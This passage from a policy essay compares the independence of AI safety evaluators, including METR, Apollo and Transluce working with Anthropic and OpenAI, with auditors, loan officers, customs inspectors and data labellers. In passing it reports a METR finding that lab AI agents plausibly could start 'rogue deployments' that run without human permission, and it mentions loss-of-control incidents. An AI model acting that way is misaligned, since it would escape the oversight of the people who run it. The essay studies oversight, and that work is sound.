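The Gujarat trial's most important similarity to AI evaluation is that, under the old system, the party under scrutiny chose and paid its auditor. Evaluators who already refuse developers' fees would gain little from central payment, but they could still benefit if developers could not veto their assignment.

The biggest difference is in what a second team can recheck. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Two AI evaluators can run the same test questions and compare scores, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is adequate. A bonus for matching the back-check could push evaluators towards the checks that are easiest to repeat and away from the open-ended probing that finds new problems, such as the flaw that METR found at Anthropic. The bonus in Gujarat didn't have this drawback, because the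 regulator already knew which pollutants it cared about.

Gujarat also had more auditors to choose from than AI evaluation does. Forty-two private firms audited the plants in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. Few AI evaluation organisations could test for every kind of danger. If only two can test a model for biological risks, choosing between them at random offers little protection.

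About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year, although the law threatened them with closure. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't submit one. Outside evaluation of AI is still largely voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide can avoid it more easily than the plants could avoid audits, and random assignment might give them another reason to.

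The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors they checked. A permanent scheme would need some way to monitor the back-checkers.

### Loan officers near the end of their term

In Abbink's laboratory game, rotation worked by making an official's goodwill less worth buying. A study of bank lending suggests that rotation can also help because a successor may discover what the previous person left out.

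Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, examined the Argentine branch of a large multinational bank. Every month, its loan officers rated how likely the business borrowers they looked after were to repay. An officer who lowered a rating was admitting that their own client was in trouble. The bank recommended that no officer stay with the same borrower for more than three years.

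The researchers compared each rating with the ratings that other banks gave the same borrower, because a rating may change over three years due to the borrower's finances rather than the officer's honesty. Their 2008 draft reports that during the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic than those of other banks and less useful for predicting default. Both trends reversed in the third year, as a change of officer approached.

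At the end of the second year, borrowers with the best rating defaulted as often as those with the second best, once the researchers allowed for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, the two groups' default rates differed by 28 percentage points. The bank's computer-generated rating, which officers could not adjust, showed no such pattern. Officers who ended up keeping their borrowers also became more candid in the third year, so expecting a successor was enough to change how they rated borrowers.

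Officers had good reason to report bad news themselves. An officer who lowered a borrower's rating in the third year later managed about 15% fewer borrowers, which the researchers treat as a sign of a damaged career. But the damage was two to four times as great if the officer's successor exposed the problem. Successors lost nothing by reporting bad news in their first six months, since nobody could blame them for it. Rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were probably secure already.

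Rotation made the loan officers' reports more candid without any obvious loss of knowledge. The most candid reports came from outgoing officers, who knew the borrowers best, and around a scheduled change the new officers' ratings predicted default just as well as the old ones. The rule's weakness was that officers knew roughly when a successor would arrive, so their reports got worse for two years before they got better. An unpredictable date might have kept them careful throughout, though the bank did not try this.

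An AI evaluator who approved a developer's safeguards last year is in a similar position to a loan officer whose client is struggling, since a harsher report now would cast doubt on the earlier one. A successor could help, but only if they also test something their predecessor examined, such as an earlier model or a monitoring system that has changed little. If they test only the newest model, the predecessor can always say that the problem is new.

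Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) found in *Costs of Job Rotation* that rotating loan officers can also make their work worse. They explain this by distinguishing hard information, such as a repayment record, from soft information, such as an impression of whether a borrower is trustworthy. If a loan fails soon after a handover and the evidence is mostly soft, managers can't tell whether to blame the officer who left or the one who arrived, so both can put in less effort without being caught.

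AI evaluation produces both hard information, such as test scores, transcripts and code, and soft information, such as an evaluator's sense of which team at the developer tends to play down problems. A successor can review the hard information, but the soft information may be lost when the evaluator leaves. Rotation is therefore safer for testing models than for judging how a company makes decisions, unless evaluators write down their impressions and the reasons for them.

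### New partners and new audit firms

Some countries require partner rotation for financial auditors, in which the audit firm keeps the client but puts a different senior accountant in charge. Others require firm rotation, in which the client has to hire a different firm. The United States chose partner rotation after the collapse of Enron. Three former heads of its financial regulator spoke in favour of firm rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

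Much of the evidence on partner rotation comes from China, which has required it since 2004. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used records of audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors get a company to make to its draft accounts. These records show which mistakes the auditor caught, which the published accounts alone do not. The researchers found that audits were better in the years just before and after a compulsory change of partner. The new partner's fresh perspective can't explain the improvement before the change. That improvement fits the pattern among loan officers, who became more careful when they expected someone to look over their work.

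In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) studied 273 listed Chinese companies and found that audits improved in the three years after a change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Rotation did not improve audits where the law was more developed, perhaps because the threat of legal action already kept auditors careful. These findings suggest that rotation could help in AI evaluation because legal penalties for bad work are weak, but that it might not because few organisations compete.

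Auditors and clients can also get round the rule. In China a partner may return to a former client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that a return was more likely when the company had just been through large audit adjustments, so some companies may have wanted their old partner back after dealing with a tougher one. Returning partners also attached warnings or reservations to their former clients' accounts less often, which suggests they treated those clients more favourably. CUHK Business School also warns that outgoing and incoming Chinese auditors often know each other well, so a successor may be reluctant to expose a friend's mistakes.

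Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms, and gives a better idea of the drawbacks. The accounting researcher Mara Cameran and her colleagues found that new firms spent more hours on the audit than usual but charged less. The quality of the audited accounts was also lower in the first few years than later. Italian companies still chose their next auditor, so firms had to compete for their favour, which may explain the low fees. The lower quality in the early years suggests that a new firm takes time to learn how a company works.

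Partner rotation probably loses less knowledge than replacing the firm, because the firm keeps its files and the junior staff who know the client. Fracassi and colleagues found that an individual analyst's familiarity with a company mattered more than the agency's, which also favours rotating individuals. But an AI evaluation organisation that changed the person leading its work on a developer would still depend on that developer for access.

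### Customs officers who got round the rules

Customs offices rotate staff mainly to prevent bribery, so they are a good place to study how people get around rotation. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, found that rotation is widely used but that there is little field evidence that it works.

The most striking success it reports is from Moldova, which moved 168 customs staff in the second half of 2002. After the office in the town of Cahul replaced 80% of its staff, it collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. The figure comes from the customs administration, and a few unusually large shipments that week could explain it. In Kenya, 70% of 107 people working in customs agreed that rotation had increased revenue, but they had a stake in the answer, and the survey recorded their opinions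 rather than measuring revenue.

The cases where rotation failed are more informative. In Mexico a secretary sold the confidential rotation schedule to criminal groups, who then knew which officers would be working where. In Benin some officers paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then took more bribes to recover the money. In Serbia during the 1990s, corrupt networks were large enough to adapt when officers moved to other border crossings. Superiors can also use transfers to punish honest staff, and Turkish police officers told a researcher that their superiors applied the rotation policy unfairly.

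Rotation may also make middlemen more valuable. U4 describes an economic model by Güzin Bayar in which it is no longer worthwhile for traders to befriend each new officer, but it is for a broker, who can sell the connection to many traders. Under some conditions, this increases corruption. Faster rotation can prevent the increase by making even the broker's effort unprofitable. In AI, a consultant who advises several developers and knows most of the evaluators could act as a similar broker.

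Random assignment can also fail, as it did at Madagascar's main port, where a computer was supposed to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. The economist Cyril Chalendard and his colleagues found that certain inspectors handled declarations from certain brokers far more often than chance would allow. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. When an outside body took over the assignments, the original method of manipulation stopped working, but the people involved found another.

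The study detected the manipulation by looking for inspectors who received more of a broker's declarations than chance would explain. Suppose ten inspectors share the work equally and a broker submits 100 declarations. Each inspector should get about ten, and chance will usually keep the number between four and 16. An inspector who gets 30 almost certainly did not get them by chance.

The same test would be much weaker in AI, where there are far fewer cases. If five evaluators are equally likely to get each of ten assignments, a given evaluator would get two on average but has about a one in eight chance of getting four or more. Detecting moderate favouritism from the results alone would take years of assignments, so whoever runs such a scheme would need to make each draw verifiable when it happens, for instance by holding it in public. According to J-PAL, Gujarat's software leaves auditors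 and officials no discretion over who audits which plant, but this protection depends on controlling who can alter the software.

Rotating customs officers also has drawbacks. Agencies pay for moves and training, and officers lose their knowledge of local traders and routines. U4 cites a 2017 case in El Salvador in which poor planning left transferred staff without the access they needed and caused widespread delays. Rotated AI evaluators could similarly lose the first week of a short testing period waiting for system access.

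### Watchdogs who work on site

Embedded evaluators most resemble inspectors who usually work on the premises of the company they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can walk around, attend meetings and talk to operators every day. The commission normally limits them to seven years at one site.

Seven years is more than twice the three-year limit used in Gujarat and at the Argentine bank. The case for it is that nuclear plants are complicated, change slowly and differ from one another, so an inspector's knowledge of a plant stays useful for years. No trial has compared longer and shorter terms for these inspectors, so the limit is a judgement about when the danger of familiarity outweighs the value of that knowledge. An AI developer's systems change much faster, which makes a shorter term easier to justify.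 Two evaluators with staggered terms would preserve some of the knowledge, since one of them would always know the company.

The evidence on bank examiners is less reassuring. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. Some supervisors worked inside the largest banks. The people Beim interviewed said supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one recalled seeing signs of capture within three weeks of starting the job.

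This was one person's impression after a disaster, when people tend to look for someone to blame, and Beim did not compare on-site examiners with others. If the impression is even roughly right, a limit of several years is far too long to prevent this kind of influence. METR's first placement at Anthropic also lasted three weeks.

Beim's interviewees were also afraid to contradict their superiors at the New York Fed. An examiner could notice a problem at a bank, resist the bank's explanation and still keep quiet because colleagues expected agreement. Moving that examiner to another bank would not have helped. The loan officers in Argentina became candid because someone would soon check their work and because their bank punished concealment more heavily than bad news. An evaluation organisation that sends staff to work inside a developer would need to assure them that it, too, will treat concealment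 more harshly than bad news, particularly when an unwelcome finding could endanger their next placement.

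## The recorded ties between AI evaluators and developers

AI evaluators have disclosed much of the public evidence about their ties to developers, on their websites and in notes to their reports. Journalists have also reported contract terms and accounts from people involved in negotiations. These records show that many ties exist, but they rarely show whether a tie changed a finding, because readers almost never see what an evaluator would have written without the tie.

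### Evaluators who refuse fees

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its website lists backers including the Audacious Project (a funding scheme housed at the conference organiser TED), several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it "significant free tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill model use).

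In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Under that rule, an organisation could draw 40% of its money from developers' staff and still truthfully say that no developer paid it. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

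METR could perhaps pay for its own use of public models if a developer stopped providing free tokens, but donations cannot buy it early access to unreleased models. CNBC (2026) reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in the whole of 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years.

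METR at first had very little control over its access to the models it tested. It tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude while it was still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. METR later wrote that this work should not be considered an audit of either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It could not train GPT-4 further to see what else the model might learn to do, and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

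Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators still often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a pre-release test. A friendly contact who hints at the release date a month ahead is therefore doing an evaluator a considerable favour, which no funding page would list.

### Evaluators who accept payment

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, either in fees or by covering their use of its models, though some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, but assessors could still hope to be hired again. That hope may be part of why the factory auditors studied by Short and colleagues found fewer violations when the factory paid.

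OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with these assessors. The assessors must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work and must keep results from unreleased models confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract terms are also confidential, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to disclose them.

Evaluators can find it hard to fund themselves through donations alone, as did Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. In an update on its first 18 months, Apollo Research (2024) listed partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and said it was starting others with Amazon and Microsoft. It was still looking for philanthropists who would commit at least a million dollars on a recurring basis, and its leaders were spending much of their time fundraising. In January 2026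 Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

A for-profit evaluator can take investment and sell services, so it needs donors less. But few organisations want to buy tests of the most advanced models, and the developers are the most obvious customers. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that raised $40 million in August 2026, may have a wider choice of customers because it measures how well models do industry-specific tasks and could sell that information to businesses that use the models.

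### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 to test AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not say so publicly until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved no more than about 2%.

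Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know OpenAI was paying. After a complaint appeared online in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors.

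OpenAI's funding gave it ownership of the 300 problems it had commissioned and access to most of the solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch would hold back the solutions to 50 problems as a check. No public evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement. But people learned about the funding and access just after reading about OpenAI's remarkable score on the test, which made it hard for either organisation to dispel suspicion.

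In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and published a score of about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems to get its earlier, higher score, so the gap does not mean that the earlier score was dishonest. OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed Epoch's figure, and its publication is some evidence that the funding had not stopped Epoch from reporting unfavourable results. The record shows that Epoch failed to disclose the funding, but not that it favoured OpenAI in its scoring.

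### Careers and shared offices

Several prominent evaluators used to work for developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and gave up his seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK government's institute.

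People also move from evaluators to developers. Tomek Korbak of the UK institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research led a well-known 2025 paper on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Both later worked at OpenAI.

These prominent cases do not show how common such moves are. Nobody appears to have published a count, or to have compared evaluators' writing about their future employers with their writing about other developers. Cornaggia and colleagues could make that comparison for credit analysts because each rating had a named analyst and other agencies had rated the same firm. But AI evaluations typically have many authors, and two organisations seldom publish comparable verdicts on the same model.

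Some evaluators also share a workplace with developers' staff. NPR reports that METR has disclosed working out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some employees of AI developers. An evaluator there could get to know a developer's engineers well without entering the developer's offices. The Center for Democracy and Technology's description of evaluators and developers as socially entangled seems fair on this evidence, but it mostly describes their contact, not how that contact affects the evaluators' reports.

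### What METR left out

The most direct evidence that relationships affect AI evaluators comes from one of the evaluators, METR. In early 2026, it studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and let it read the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the project's design and smaller judgement calls.

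METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and the companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims.

Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, but it becomes bias if the evaluator keeps equally weak claims that favour the company. METR does not say in its summary whether it applied the same standard to favourable and unfavourable claims. It stands by its conclusions, which were uncomfortable for the companies. It judged that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The relationships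 evidently affected what METR included and how hard it pushed, but there is no sign that they reversed its overall conclusion.

METR also let any company withdraw without public notice until the company approved the release of its information. Suppose six companies join such a project and the two with the worst results drop out. The published report could describe the other four accurately and still make the industry look safer than it is, even if the evaluator was unbiased. Nothing suggests that a company withdrew from METR's project, but under these terms readers would not know if one had.

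The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. METR's practice still varies by project. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of an unpaid assessment of its Opus 5.5 model, but METR approved the final text.

METR was more open about changes to its review of part of an Anthropic risk report. It published both the original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned revisions, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). Readers could therefore judge whether METR had corrected a mistake or made a concession. The original may still have been gentler because METR expected to work with Anthropic again.

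### The first embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly followed and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to carry out embedded evaluation, led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that Anthropic thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

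Accenture and Anthropic had also run a joint business group since December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. If an evaluation put customers off Claude, Accenture could lose sales as well as an evaluation contract. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, opposed this kind of double role.

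A month later Anthropic listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, meaning that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole could no doubt survive losing Anthropic's business, so it might well meet this standard, but the Faculty staff who run the project could have much more to lose. Moore and colleagues made the same point about the partner in charge of a large audit client.

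### Who controls publication

Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings, said that judging a model's risk sometimes requires information a company regards as secret, which leads to arguments over redactions.

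Both companies' accounts differed from Reuters'. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Reuters' sources were anonymous. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October, so its negotiators may have started with demands they expected to drop.

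Under terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object to a redaction publicly without revealing what was redacted.

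Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this access as a way for the company to be publicly accountable for decisions that rest on information it can't publish. The paper also compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Even so, Beim's interviews at the New York Fed suggest that examiners can become too deferential.

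Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

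Anthropic understandably starts cautiously with an organisation it has not yet trusted with secrets. But the tiers give a new evaluator an incentive to please the company in its first few reports, which are also the ones the company can block. In the repeated game described earlier, promotion to a higher tier would be a large favour that a lenient evaluator could expect in the next round. An evaluator in the top tier has less to gain from leniency, though it could still lose its place.

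### Exclusive evaluators

The companies also discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters. The worry about leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator can give away a secret without handing over documents. Someone who has watched one developer solve a training problem might reveal the approach just by asking another developer why it has not tried it.

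Exclusivity could also give evaluators access to more information. Anthropic withholds its models' design from evaluators partly because they may work for other companies, according to Clubic's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It might share more with an evaluator who worked for no other company.

But an exclusive evaluator has more to lose. Suppose, in the terms of the earlier game, that access to each of four developers is worth 10 to an evaluator in every round, and that a lenient report subtracts 4 for conscience and risk. If the evaluator works with all four and falls out with one, it loses 10 a round and keeps 30, so leniency is worthwhile if it values the next round at 40% or more of the present one. If it instead assigns all its staff to one developer and gets access worth 40, a falling-out would lose it all 40, and leniency is worthwhile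 even if it values the next round at only 10% of the present one.

These numbers are based on the assumption that an evaluator that falls out with its only developer cannot find another. The evaluator would lose much less if another developer hired it immediately. That seems unlikely soon after it has learned a competitor's secrets, since the first developer might object and the second might wonder how well the evaluator would keep secrets.

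Exclusivity also makes it harder for evaluators to know what is normal. An evaluator who has seen monitoring at several companies can tell when another company's is poor, but one who has seen it at only one company must rely more on what that company's engineers consider adequate. If every developer had exclusive evaluators, fewer would be left to give a second opinion.

Anthropic and METR protect secrets another way. The six embedded staff work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded staff's work. This restricts the people who hold the secrets without tying all of METR to one developer. OpenAI announced plans in November for two assessments with METR, so the proposed ban evidently does not cover METR as a whole.

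Like exclusivity, the separation limits who can check the team's work. METR colleagues outside the team would be well placed to notice if the six had started to sound like Anthropic employees, but they can't check the evidence behind the team's conclusions.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In October OpenAI fired three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Balesni and Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed that account. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that close work with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its approach.

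The public evidence does not settle who is right, because neither the messages nor the policies that OpenAI says the employees broke appear to be public. Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could affect evaluations, because employees will say less to evaluators if they think talking to them might end their careers. Charnock and colleagues expect embedding to produce informal candour, but that depends on employees feeling safe.

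Korbak and Balesni's careers suggest that staff moves, usually seen as a concern, may also help evaluators. People who leave an evaluator for a developer may keep useful contacts and a commitment to outside scrutiny. If so, evaluators could learn things the developer would prefer to keep private through some of the same personal ties that could make them more lenient.

### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

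On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. The table compares the terms that Apollo and Transluce accepted with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
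| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records and pre-approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and no results on internal-only models may appear |

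Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is unusually frank about its terms with OpenAI. It writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace. OpenAI, the company being assessed, must also approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for conflicts of interest.

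Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee, unlike the public, can read about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The broader assessment could be valuable, but Transluce will write its report on the pilot before the two have settled the details of that assessment.

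Apollo says it cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This should stop Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also means that an engineer's informal warning may not reach the public unless the company confirms it. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

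If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised this arrangement in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

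Goodfire's role is the least like an independent checker's. It studies the inner workings of models, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a later sale still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

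Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has the final say over too much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones discloses that it has a conflict of interest because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but readers can easily check its criticism of the assessors' access against their published terms. The criticism appeared before the assessors' reports, so it does not establish whether those terms will make the reports lenient.

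### Evaluators who published unwelcome findings

Evaluators with close ties to developers have repeatedly published information that developers might have preferred to keep private. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack is the clearest example. OpenAI first offered them two days at its offices, though they eventually spent six there, and they received the fuller transcripts they had asked for only on the last of their three visits.

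The report is good evidence that a close relationship does not always silence an evaluator. But Hugging Face was the victim of the attack and knew about it, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. An evaluator has much more freedom to be lenient about a problem that only the developer knows about.

METR and Redwood also disclosed how the relationship had affected the text. According to Reuters, they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted some non-public information. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that a wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the text.

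The public would lose if developers stopped inviting investigators, so wanting to keep those invitations is not selfish, but it could still make a report too mild. To estimate the effect, someone could give independent readers unlabelled drafts from before and after OpenAI's comments and ask how serious the incident seemed in each. This comparison would miss any softening before the first draft.

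Another weakness of the investigation was that it relied heavily on AI agents, because there was so much material to analyse. The researchers warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were overconfident. If the report overlooked something important, the cause may have been too little time and poor tools rather than a wish to please OpenAI.

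A developer may welcome an alarming report about its own work. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its development of new models. NPR reported that the assessment caused concern in the field and led to calls for regulation. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for slower development of advanced models, and a report that AI was accelerating this work arguably supported his case. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety commitments would be a stronger test of METR's independence.

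OpenAI's decision to work with METR again, less than three months after the Hugging Face report, counts against the simple prediction that a critical evaluator loses access. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. It had promised outside assessments in the White House accord, and California sued it the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Dropping the best-known evaluator then would have looked like retaliation. Far fewer people would notice if a developer stopped inviting a smaller evaluator, and developers do not publish lists of those they have dropped.

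## Labellers, raters and the companies that hire them

Outside evaluators can often publish their disagreements with a developer, and METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. When a labeller disagrees with a client, usually only a reviewer finds out, and the reviewer can reject the work. The client or vendor often grades labellers by comparing their answers with its own, and the grades affect their pay and whether they get more work. Labellers therefore gain by guessing what the client wants, even if the client has never done them a favour.

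Suppose a rater thinks answer A is better but sees a 70% chance that the reviewer prefers B. If the rater earns $1 for an accepted judgement and nothing for a rejected one, choosing A earns 30 cents on average and choosing B earns 70. In the repeated game described earlier, leniency was worthwhile only if the evaluator cared enough about future dealings. Here the rater gains from choosing B even on a single item with a reviewer they will never meet again, so rotation would not remove this incentive.

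Guessing what the reviewer would choose improves the labels if the reviewer is right more often than the rater. It makes them worse if the reviewer is mistaken, or if the client needs the rater's own opinion, for example to learn which answer ordinary users would prefer. Vendors often check quality by giving the same item to several labellers and treating agreement as a sign of accuracy, but this could miss the problem because labellers who all guess the same client's preferences will also agree.

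### Deferring to the client

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks in 2019 at two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and interviewed 24 labellers, managers and engineers. When they asked people at labelling companies what quality meant, nearly all said some version of doing what the client expects.

In Buenos Aires, a large company gave several annotation firms the same trial job, counting and classifying vehicles in video from a petrol station, and planned to hire whichever firm did it best. Unusually, the client let the annotators choose the categories. They were unsure whether an SUV counted as a car, and several worried about not knowing what the client wanted. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," a quality analyst said.

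A reviewer at the same firm recalled an earlier project where she was sure of her interpretation until the client said the work was wrong. She then decided she had been wrong all along. She may well have been, but her account suggests that deference can change what labellers believe as well as what they submit.

Annotators at a firm in Sofia sorted photographs of faces by sex, age and seven ethnic labels supplied by the client, and said this was easy. When asked how he could tell whether a woman was over 65, the annotator managing the project zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said that everything was clear. The firm's founder said that in cases of doubt they asked the client and "usually obey everything that they say". An intern suspected that clients preferred a firm that didn't ask too many questions. If so, a firm competing for contracts has a reason to keep quiet about bad categories,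 even if its annotators notice the problem.

Both firms hired people with few alternatives. The Buenos Aires firm paid $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, and recruited mainly from very poor neighbourhoods. The Sofia firm employed refugees and migrants, mostly as freelancers paid by the picture. Miceli and colleagues chose such firms partly because they expected tensions over power to be easier to see there, so labellers elsewhere may defer less. They did not compare the labels with correct answers, so their study describes how deference works but does not measure how many labels it changed.

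Many annotators in Sofia knew little about the purpose of their work. One, who managed a project labelling pictures of damaged cars, could not say why the client wanted the labels. Such annotators can follow instructions, but they can hardly bias their labels in favour of a product they don't know about.

AI developers now also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers, often through online marketplaces. These experts may have other income and may know more than the reviewer, and both make it easier to disagree. But a marketplace can give less work to people whose judgements reviewers reject, so an expert who wants more hours faces the same choice as the rater in the example above.

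### Hints and unexpected pay rises

People may try to please whoever is asking, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. When study participants give the answers they think the researcher wants, this is called an experimenter demand effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated how large the effect could be by telling participants in 11 standard tasks what the researchers hoped to see.

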